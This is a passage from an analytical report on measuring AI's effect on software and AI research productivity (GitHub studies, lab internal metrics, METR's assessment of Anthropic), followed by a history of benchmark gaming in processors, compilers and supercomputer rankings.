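A public target also tempts people to game it by splitting work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so splitting does not explain the rise. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer left a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled the gap. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is evidence against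 a sudden collapse in quality but would not reveal code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. Uplift metrics can also leave out much of what matters, since the company's chosen number captured the doubling but not the change in review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A comparison with developers of the same year would have been unsafe, because many of those probably used AI without leaving a public trace. The effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption mostly shrink on the way from writing code to publishing a new version of the software. The exception is that agents working on their own raise pull requests more than commits, probably because they create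 pull requests themselves:

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits (saved sets of changes) | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Agents that work on their own | +658% | +34% | +72% | no estimate |

Adding up the columns gives the figures that Eastwood reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management in September, in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Coding activity rose by as much as 180%, and releases rose by 30%. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 180% includes agents that work on their own, while the 30% excludes them since they can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140%, still far more than releases.

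Some of the increase in commits may also reflect busy periods in which people happen to try new tools. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two non-AI tools. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other, which may itself make developers more productive, raised them by 23%. Busy periods therefore can't account for most of the gain.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks such as review and testing. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Two numbers describe the combination: θ, the weight on the previous stage's output, and σ, which measures how easily that output can replace human effort. If σ is below 1, even unlimited output from one stage can raise the next stage's output by a factor of at most

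(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. So if AI wrote unlimited code but helped with nothing else, developers would change only 59% more files. Developers working alongside agents already exceed this limit, changing 187% more files, which suggests that agents also help with the later stages. The bottleneck may ease as agents take over more of that work.

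More releases also don't necessarily mean more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet.

A third dataset points to the same bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity more than it raised software output. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. He et al. also found slower reviews at their company, but no increase in rounds of revision. It is therefore unclear whether reviewers face worse code or more of it.

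### Why uplift rarely makes a headline

Uplift studies are expensive for the precision they provide. In the first METR trial, the 143 hours of labelled recordings were 29% of the total, so the developers worked for about 490 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $74,000, not counting the researchers' time. The resulting confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide, and halving it would take about four times as many tasks. The cost also rises as models improve, because someone has to do the no-AI tasks by hand. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it costs $100 in one condition and $1,000 in the other.

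Results also arrive late. METR started its second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR added Opus 4.6 to its time horizon chart in the month the model came out. If He and colleagues are right that most of the productivity gain takes months of use to appear, an uplift study could not have been that quick even with unlimited money.

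It is also getting harder to recruit a control group that works without AI. METR has considered running shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning each person to work either always or never with AI. The second option would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. A pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

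This design can compare models without requiring anyone to give up AI. But it measures the gain from one model to the next, not how much either helps compared with working by hand. It also requires a fixed task with an easily scored outcome, in this case running time, so it shares some of the narrowness of autonomy benchmarks. METR published the pilot on November 30, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

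How much AI raises productivity depends heavily on who is working and on what, so it would be hard for even a cheap, fast study to produce a ranking of models that holds for most users. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in newer repositories and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside developers more than tripled the commits of the least active quarter of developers but raised those of the most active quarter by 62%. Commits rose by 199% among people who adopted Claude Code and by 43% among those who adopted GitHub's equivalent, but the two tools may attract different people, which could explain the gap.

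He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three Claude models released during their study. As a check, they added a dummy release date in August 2025, before any of the three had come out, and it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did. The check is imperfect because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that month. But each of the three releases also coincided with a steep rise in AI use across the company, so the effect of a new model is hard to separate from the effect of heavier use.

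## How do labs measure AI's effect on their own research?

A lab can study uplift among its own staff without paying anyone to give up AI, because it already logs code changes, agent sessions and experiments. These logs cover months of real work by some of the heaviest users of AI, the people most likely to be missing from METR's second trial. But a lab usually has no comparable group working without AI, so it compares current work with its own earlier work, which was done by different staff with fewer chips and on other projects.

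### Eight times as much code

The best-known of these comparisons is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, according to Fortune (2026).

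Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if the new code were as useful as the old, eight times as much code would not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time horizon paper, tried in July 2026 to work out what the figure implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total useful output rises because of AI. Kwa started with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

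Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Y is research output, q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of other work (such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues), and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. When β is one half, Y is the square root of the product of q_n and q_o, the same rule the earlier example used for documents and pull requests.

Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by M and doesn't help with anything else. Dividing the new output by the old one gives

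(M × q_n)^β × q_o^(1−β) / (q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)) = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

### Why the estimate barely moves, and what does move it

Cobb-Douglas assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If researchers need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, extra code should be worth much less. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula, in which σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. If g is how much faster people code with AI, and they divide their time in the most productive way, then

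U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where U is researcher uplift. Anthropic published M but not g. With σ = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, U is (g + 1)/2 and M is g²/U. Setting M to 8 gives a g of about 4.8 and an uplift of 2.91. Kwa's results for other values of σ are similar:

| σ | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
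|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little reason to spend extra time on it, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. That would free many hours for the rest of the job. When code is a good substitute, they move most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough. The differences in coding speed and time spent coding nearly cancel out. Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible because they would mean people code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time on it.

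The close agreement is partly luck. For σ near 1, the change in the logarithm of uplift is approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The square bracket is zero when M is about 7.39 (ln M = 2), and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. If code output had risen 50-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.7 with σ = 0.5 and 13.5 with σ = 2. So if Anthropic's code output keeps growing, this method will become less informative.

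The result is also much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people found reasonable, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty. Eight times as much code would imply an uplift of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70%.

AI may also write longer code to do the same job. Kwa took a rough estimate of this from METR's early 2025 trial, where developers' changes were about 1.83 times as long when AI was allowed. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, which lowers the simple estimate of uplift to about 2.1. The 1.83 figure comes from only ten developers and has a confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57. That range would put uplift between 1.8 and 2.6.

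Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. AI probably already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Code per person then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters, though newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones. But Kwa adds that people who produce this much code may stop reading it, which could let it bloat further.

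AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than code that an expensive experiment depends on. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, or to between 1.84 and 2.08 if the code is also 1.83 times as long. Researchers may also write code that hardly advances their research, either because writing it has become easy or because they enjoy it. The formulas assume that researchers divide their time rationally, so some of this extra code would be counted as progress.

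The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues gives more reason for caution, since developers working alongside agents wrote 8.4 times as much code but published only 20% more releases. With β at 0.5, Kwa's formula would predict 2.9 times the output. The comparison doesn't refute the formula, because a release can contain more than it used to and most GitHub developers aren't AI researchers.

Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone provide an uplift of about 2.5, and probably more than 2. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

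### From researcher uplift to research speedup

Research speedup is the factor by which a lab's progress accelerates. It should be smaller than researcher uplift because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Correcting for longer code lowers the uplift estimate to 2.1 and the speedup to about 1.5. Doubling the pace of research would require an uplift of about 3.5. The labour exponent is also uncertain, and if it were 0.7, an uplift of 2.83 would be enough.

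This helps reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress. Doubling matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. But the same rule makes Anthropic's staff survey hard to believe. The median respondent in March reported producing four times as much with AI, which would imply a speedup of 2.1.

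Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the survey question, say how long people spent answering it, and state what senior staff believe the true figure is. METR (2026) similarly complained in May that the results of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions.

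### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more detail about how the company's researchers use agents. It reports that before June, the agents' total running time was below the researchers' total working time. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

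These figures measure inputs to research, so a lab could raise them by running agents on worthless tasks. OpenAI also tracked activity that is closer to results. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though available computing power had also grown. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one support team stopped holding office hours. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents wrote.

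OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so even this measurement of real work favours tasks that are easy to check.

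In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results for tasks completed without anyone stepping in:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Median usage had reached $2,400 per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. But researchers complained about agents' judgment and "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

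*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). The overall success rate can therefore rise just because people delegate different work. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, shifting a fifth of all tasks from inference code to training-run checks would raise the overall rate by 11 percentage points, even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, and that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

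The 46% figure measures autonomy on real work. If a researcher corrects an agent once and gets a good result in half the usual time, the researcher has gained a lot, but the task doesn't count towards the 46%. Anthropic's comparable but broader index estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it also doesn't measure how much time the supervisor saved.

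### Do real tasks contradict the time horizon?

Naam argues, using figures from OpenAI and Google, that the well-known charts are badly wrong. He compares the companies' 80% horizons on their own work with predictions of models' time horizons on METR's tasks, based on their Epoch Capabilities Index scores. For the same models, the predictions are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on September 1, the prediction was 26.7 hours, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

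OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If tasks of two to four hours count as 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7, METR's formula gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and it hardly grew, as Naam says. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. The two horizons grew at different rates because success rose so much on the longer tasks that the curve became shallower. These numbers are very approximate, because each curve has only two data points and the 80% horizon is far below the shortest tasks in the data. They still suggest that Naam's conclusion about slow progress depends heavily on the choice of 80%.

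Naam argues that the gap exists because benchmarks use tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR's results support this, since models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But the two measurements also differ in other ways.

METR and OpenAI may be using different people's time to set the length of a task. METR uses the time taken by newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers when METR compared the two. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would take, this difference alone would reduce a gap of 33 times to between about two and seven times, and the two sets of numbers could mostly agree.

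Researchers also give agents harder work as models improve. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks. The success rate would understate the models' progress if tasks within each length range also became harder, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks agents handle well. Only a fixed set of real tasks, given to each successive model, would separate the two effects, and that set would itself be a benchmark.

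Some of the tasks researchers delegate may also be impossible, because the idea doesn't work or the instructions leave out something essential. No model can succeed at 80% of its tasks if more than a fifth of them are impossible. Excluding impossible tasks raises the horizon, but not enough to close the gap. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about half an hour instead of 16 minutes.

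Critics have also told Naam that the Epoch Capabilities Index may predict time horizons poorly, and that Anthropic may be far ahead. METR's newer tests weaken the objection about the index. Recent models' 50% horizon of about a work week implies an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours, which is still 30 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. A lead by Anthropic wouldn't explain why the same models score so differently in the two settings.

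Naam is right that METR's time horizons don't show how long a task a lab can delegate without supervision. The factor of 33 is much less certain, because it combines the effects of messier work, different estimates of human time and researchers' choices about what to delegate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, but it let METR examine its internal records between August 12 and October 29, 2026. METR interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not test those models itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

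*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

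If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to the 1.77 derived from Kwa's estimate, but the agreement means little because Kwa's figure describes an earlier quarter and only the effect of coding agents. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speedup would also put the speedup from AI alone between 1.24 and 2.6 times.

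Staff reported far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would make the whole lab's research almost four times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered.

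The redactions matter more because the result is close to an important limit. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

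### How much of the estimate comes from benchmarks

The public evidence is mostly benchmark scores. METR's main public analysis uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models had raised the estimate from about 1.7. It also doesn't account for uncertainty in the scale itself, where a point may not always represent the same amount of improvement. METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed and got factors from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted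 the data about equally well.

Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could also make the later rise look larger than it is. However, METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

A faster rise in scores doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, either. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time that labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That is about the same factor as in METR's analysis, though AI could do far less of the research then. A new training method can evidently produce an acceleration of this size by itself, so METR's claim that AI caused most of the recent acceleration has to depend on other evidence.

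Besides the benchmark scores, Anthropic showed METR data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, and forecasts for a future model. Some of this could distinguish faster research from a shift towards training on checkable tasks. Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment about what the evidence showed.

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it measured may not extend to work that is hard to verify. A lab that judged its research pace by an index that scores models working alone would see little benefit from a model that was better at helping researchers choose experiments, unless that help later raised scores. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, the speedup so far comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions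 alone to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's faster progress therefore appears to come mostly from AI helping researchers, even though the public evidence for that progress is an index of models working alone.

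## How did computing benchmarks change processors, compilers and supercomputers?

Outsiders rarely see the decisions inside an AI lab that metrics might affect. The computer industry is an older and better documented case. Manufacturers have used a few benchmark scores to sell processors and supercomputers since the 1980s, and some of the engineers involved have described what companies did to raise those scores.

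A company that wants a higher benchmark score can build a different product, or it can raise the score without improving much else, for example by making its compiler treat one test program specially. (A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor, so a better compiler makes the same chip run programs faster.) An inflated score is a case of Goodhart's law, and it proves only that the company cared about the number. Evidence that benchmarks steer development has to come from changed products or from engineering effort diverted from other work.

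### From ordinary tuning to incorrect code

In the 1980s, many manufacturers quoted results on Dhrystone, a small artificial program that tests whole-number arithmetic and text handling. *Emerging trends* (Church and Alonso, 2024) retells John Mashey's talk about how he and a group of other engineers replaced Dhrystone. They all disliked it and were already testing their machines with some of the same real programs, though each company used different inputs. After the owner of a Silicon Valley bar challenged them to do better, they founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which still publishes the standard processor benchmarks.

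Mashey (1995), in a series of posts to the Usenet group comp.arch that continued until 1997, ranked the ways of tuning for a benchmark from sensible to dishonest:

| Step | What people do | Example or comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the benchmark with the compiler's ordinary optimisation setting | Many customers work this way |
| 2 | Analyse the program, try many settings and rewrite code where the rules allow it | Some customers with heavy computing needs do this too |
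| 3 | Use the benchmark to find and fix weaknesses in the compiler | Everybody does it, and it often helps other programs |
| 4 | Add new compiler settings because of the benchmark | Acceptable if the settings have other uses |
| 5 | Add an optimisation aimed at the benchmark that does little elsewhere | The i860 string copy and eqntott |
| 6 | Make the compiler recognise the benchmark itself | The search for "DONGARRA" |
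| 7 | Generate incorrect code that the benchmark happens not to expose | A Dhrystone trick on a Motorola chip |

One compiler for Intel's i860 processor used a trick to speed up Dhrystone, which spends much of its time copying a 30-character string. The compiler padded the string to 32 bytes, aligned it in memory and replaced the copying routine with four instructions. This produced scores 30 to 40% higher than expected. The trick works only if the compiler knows the string in advance, which it rarely does in real programs, and Mashey had never seen another program that could easily spend 40% of its time copying strings. If copying took 40% of Dhrystone's time and nothing else changed, a 35% higher score would mean that copying had become almost three times as fast.

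One Fortran compiler searched its input for "DONGARRA", the surname of Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist known for the LINPACK benchmark. When it found the name, it treated the program as LINPACK and produced perfect code for it. The Motorola compiler went further, producing code for Dhrystone that relied on the string being aligned in memory. The code crashed if someone changed the program so that the string wasn't aligned, even though that change is legal.

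Eqntott, a program that turns logical equations into truth tables, is harder to judge. It was one of six programs in SPEC's 1992 integer suite. Compiler writers found that optimizing a few lines of eqntott could raise the whole suite's score by about 20%. The score is the geometric mean of the six results, so eqntott alone must have become about three times as fast (1.2^6 ≈ 2.99).

Cliff Click, another participant, objected to Mashey placing this at step 5. He argued that the optimisation was a special case of processing many small numbers at once, which would also speed up work such as filtering images. Mashey had no problem with a general version, but everything he had seen suggested that compilers were looking for code almost identical to eqntott's. Click agreed that compilers usually did this, because the general version is hard to build. Both versions raised the benchmark score equally,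 so companies had little reason to do the harder and more useful work.

Intel's version also contained an error. Its compiler generated incorrect code for eqntott. With SPEC's input data, the faulty loop could stop early and still give the right answer, so a check of only the final answer missed the mistake.

### matrix300 and the value of one program in ten

SPEC's first suite came out in October 1989 and contained ten programs, including a compiler and a circuit simulator. Case (1992), in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, explains the scoring. For each program, SPEC divided the time it took on a VAX 11/780, an old reference computer, by the time it took on the machine under test. The headline score was the geometric mean of these ratios:

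SPECmark = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀)^(1/10)

One of the ten programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices, and a compiler add-on called KAP could make it run at least five times as fast. The score was a geometric mean, so a fivefold speedup on one program raised it by about 17% (5^(1/10) ≈ 1.17) if the other nine ratios stayed the same. An ordinary average of ten equal ratios would have risen by 40%. Still, the 17% gain was as large as if a chip designer had made all ten programs 17% faster.

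KAP used a technique called cache blocking. A processor has a small, fast memory called a cache, and fetching data from the much larger main memory takes far longer. To multiply two 300-by-300 matrices, the processor needs each number 300 times. At eight bytes per number, one matrix takes 720 kilobytes, and Mashey recalls that a cache of 128 kilobytes seemed huge at the time. The processor therefore had to keep fetching the same numbers from main memory. Cache blocking splits the matrices into tiles and finishes the work on a few tiles before moving on. Three tiles of 50 by 50 numbers need 60 kilobytes, so they fit in the cache, and the processor fetches each number about six times instead of 300.

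*In More Depth*, a supplement to a textbook by the computer scientists David Patterson and John Hennessy, shows how little such gains helped other programs. On an IBM workstation, an enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast but had essentially no effect on eight of the benchmark's ten programs. The workstation then ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the VAX, but most of the others only 30 to 140 times as fast. A ninefold gain on one program raises the overall score by 25%, so a customer comparing overall scores could have expected a general improvement that most programs would not have shown.

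The technique itself was sound, however. Case calls it legitimate and beneficial in many settings, and Mashey distinguishes it from the Dhrystone and eqntott tricks because it sped up ordinary programs that work on large matrices. Mashey also conjectures that SPEC encouraged better compilers. *In More Depth* offers some support, reporting that matrix300 led several companies to buy or develop special compiler technology.

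This makes matrix300 one of the clearest cases of a benchmark directing engineering effort. The work was useful, but the amount of effort companies put into it probably depended more on the scoring rule than on what customers needed. Under a geometric mean, the same percentage gain on any program raises the score equally, however few people run similar programs. A company therefore gains most by working on whichever program is easiest to speed up, such as matrix300, where a single line of code took up 99% of the running time.

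### Did chip designers change the hardware?

Compiler tricks take engineers some time, but a company can remove them in the next release. Changes to a chip are more expensive, last for years and affect every program that runs on it.

Mashey said in his talk that marketing staff had asked him and engineers at other companies to add a processor instruction that would make Dhrystone run well. The engineers objected. Church and Alonso believe that Dhrystone and similar tests did encourage companies to design pointless hardware features, but Mashey's account shows only that there was pressure to do so.

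Gee, Hill and colleagues (1993) give more direct testimony in *Cache Performance of the SPEC92 Benchmark Suite*, published in *IEEE Micro*. They report that SPEC scores had become so important that some developers chose design parameters to maximise them, even when this might slow the machines on more realistic work. They cite no source for this and name no machines, but Gee worked at Sun Microsystems, a major maker of the workstations that SPEC's benchmarks compared, so the claim probably rests on more than rumour.

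The study then simulated caches of different sizes to examine how a design tuned to SPEC might go wrong. For each of the 20 programs in the 1992 suite, it measured the miss ratio, which is the share of attempts that fail to find what the program needs in the cache. Each miss makes the processor wait for main memory. For the cache that holds a program's instructions, the miss ratios were as low as a quarter of designers' typical targets, and no program made significant use of more than 128 kilobytes.

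Real computers have cache misses more often partly because they switch between several programs and spend time in the operating system, both of which push useful data out of the cache. The SPEC programs ran one at a time and spent only 1.5% of their running time in the operating system. However, the SPEC floating-point programs (those that calculate with decimal numbers) had realistic miss ratios for data.

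An invented example shows how this could change a design. Suppose a company can build a chip with a 32-kilobyte instruction cache, or one with an 8-kilobyte cache and a clock that runs 15% faster. An instruction normally takes one cycle, and a miss costs 20 more. Gee and colleagues found average miss ratios of 0.14% and 0.77% for these two sizes on the SPEC integer programs, with one common cache layout. The second row of the table assumes that real work causes four times as many misses, which is the largest gap they found:

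| | Large cache | Small cache, faster clock | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per instruction on SPEC | 1 + 0.0014 × 20 = 1.03 | (1 + 0.0077 × 20) / 1.15 = 1.00 | Small cache, by 2% |
| Time per instruction on real work | 1 + 0.0056 × 20 = 1.11 | (1 + 0.0308 × 20) / 1.15 = 1.41 | Large cache, by 26% |

A company that looked only at its SPEC score would build the small cache and sell a much slower machine. Nobody would have cheated, and the score would accurately measure how fast the chip runs the SPEC programs.

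Mashey describes a related problem with any benchmark of fixed size. Suppose two machines are identical except that one has a cache four times as large. A program half the size of the smaller cache runs about equally fast on both. A program three times the size of the smaller cache runs far faster on the machine with the larger one. With a program 20 times the size of the smaller cache, both machines spend so much time waiting for main memory that the difference shrinks again. The apparent value of a larger cache therefore depends on the size of the benchmark program. As caches grew, the integer programs in SPEC's first suite became too small to test them.

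### The TOP500 list

Supercomputers have an even simpler headline metric. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest machines by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a version of LINPACK for large computers that solves a very large system of linear equations. The list grew out of a meeting in Mannheim in 1993 and has appeared twice a year since, according to Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* (2026).

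Dongarra and Heroux (2013), in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, argue that the HPL ranking was once a good guide to design. When HPL became prominent in the early 1990s, its rankings closely matched those that real scientific programs would have produced, and the designs manufacturers pursued to raise HPL scores also ran those programs faster. In their view, the match had weakened so much by 2013 that designing a machine for HPL could lead to the wrong choices for its actual work. They expected the gap to grow, and warned that the quickest way to reach one exaflop on HPL (a billion billion operations per second) might be a machine that scientists would not want. Dongarra was criticising the benchmark most closely associated with his own name, though he was also proposing a companion benchmark.

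The argument depends on how much arithmetic a program does with each number it fetches. HPL works on a dense matrix, in which almost every entry is nonzero. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations on n² numbers, or about (2/3)n operations per number. With a million equations, that is more than 600,000 operations per number. A machine with very fast arithmetic can therefore do well on HPL even if its memory is fairly slow, because it can fetch the next numbers while still calculating with the last ones.

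Many scientific problems, such as simulating heat or airflow, lead to sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. Programs for solving these problems multiply the matrix by a list of numbers over and over. Each time, every non-zero entry is used in just one multiplication and one addition. If memory delivers a trillion bytes a second and each entry takes eight bytes, the machine can do at most 250 billion operations a second, no matter how fast its arithmetic is. These programs also fetch data in irregular patterns, which slows memory further.

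Dongarra and Heroux give the example of Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that led the list in November 2012. It had 18,688 nodes, each with an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. In the HPL run, the graphics processors held all the data and did all the floating-point calculations. Scientific programs newly moved to Titan would typically run on the ordinary processors and pass only selected calculations to the graphics processors. Titan's score therefore exaggerated how fast those programs would run at first. This doesn't prove that Oak Ridge chose graphics processors to top the list, and Dongarra and Heroux don't claim that it did.

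A second benchmark, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), solves a sparse problem, so its score depends mainly on memory and communication. Its designers intended it to influence manufacturers. One of their two main requirements was that any change a company made to raise its HPCG score should also speed up real programs. They wrote the benchmark in C++ partly because manufacturers had neglected C++ compilers early in the development of new machines, and they hoped to change that. The rules forbid shortcuts that exploit the regular pattern of the test matrix, because real problems often don't have one.

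TOP500 (2026) announced in November that the ten leading machines had not changed since June, when China's LineShine took first place. LineShine reaches 2.198 exaflops on HPL and 22 petaflops on HPCG (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop). TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranking of June allows a comparison with other machines:

| Machine | HPL, petaflops (rank) | HPCG, petaflops (rank) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
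|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 (1st) | 22.0 (1st) | 1.0% |
| El Capitan, US | 1,809 (2nd) | 17.4 (2nd) | 1.0% |
| Frontier, US | 1,353 (3rd) | 14.1 (4th) | 1.0% |
| Aurora, US | 1,012 (4th) | 5.6 (6th) | 0.6% |
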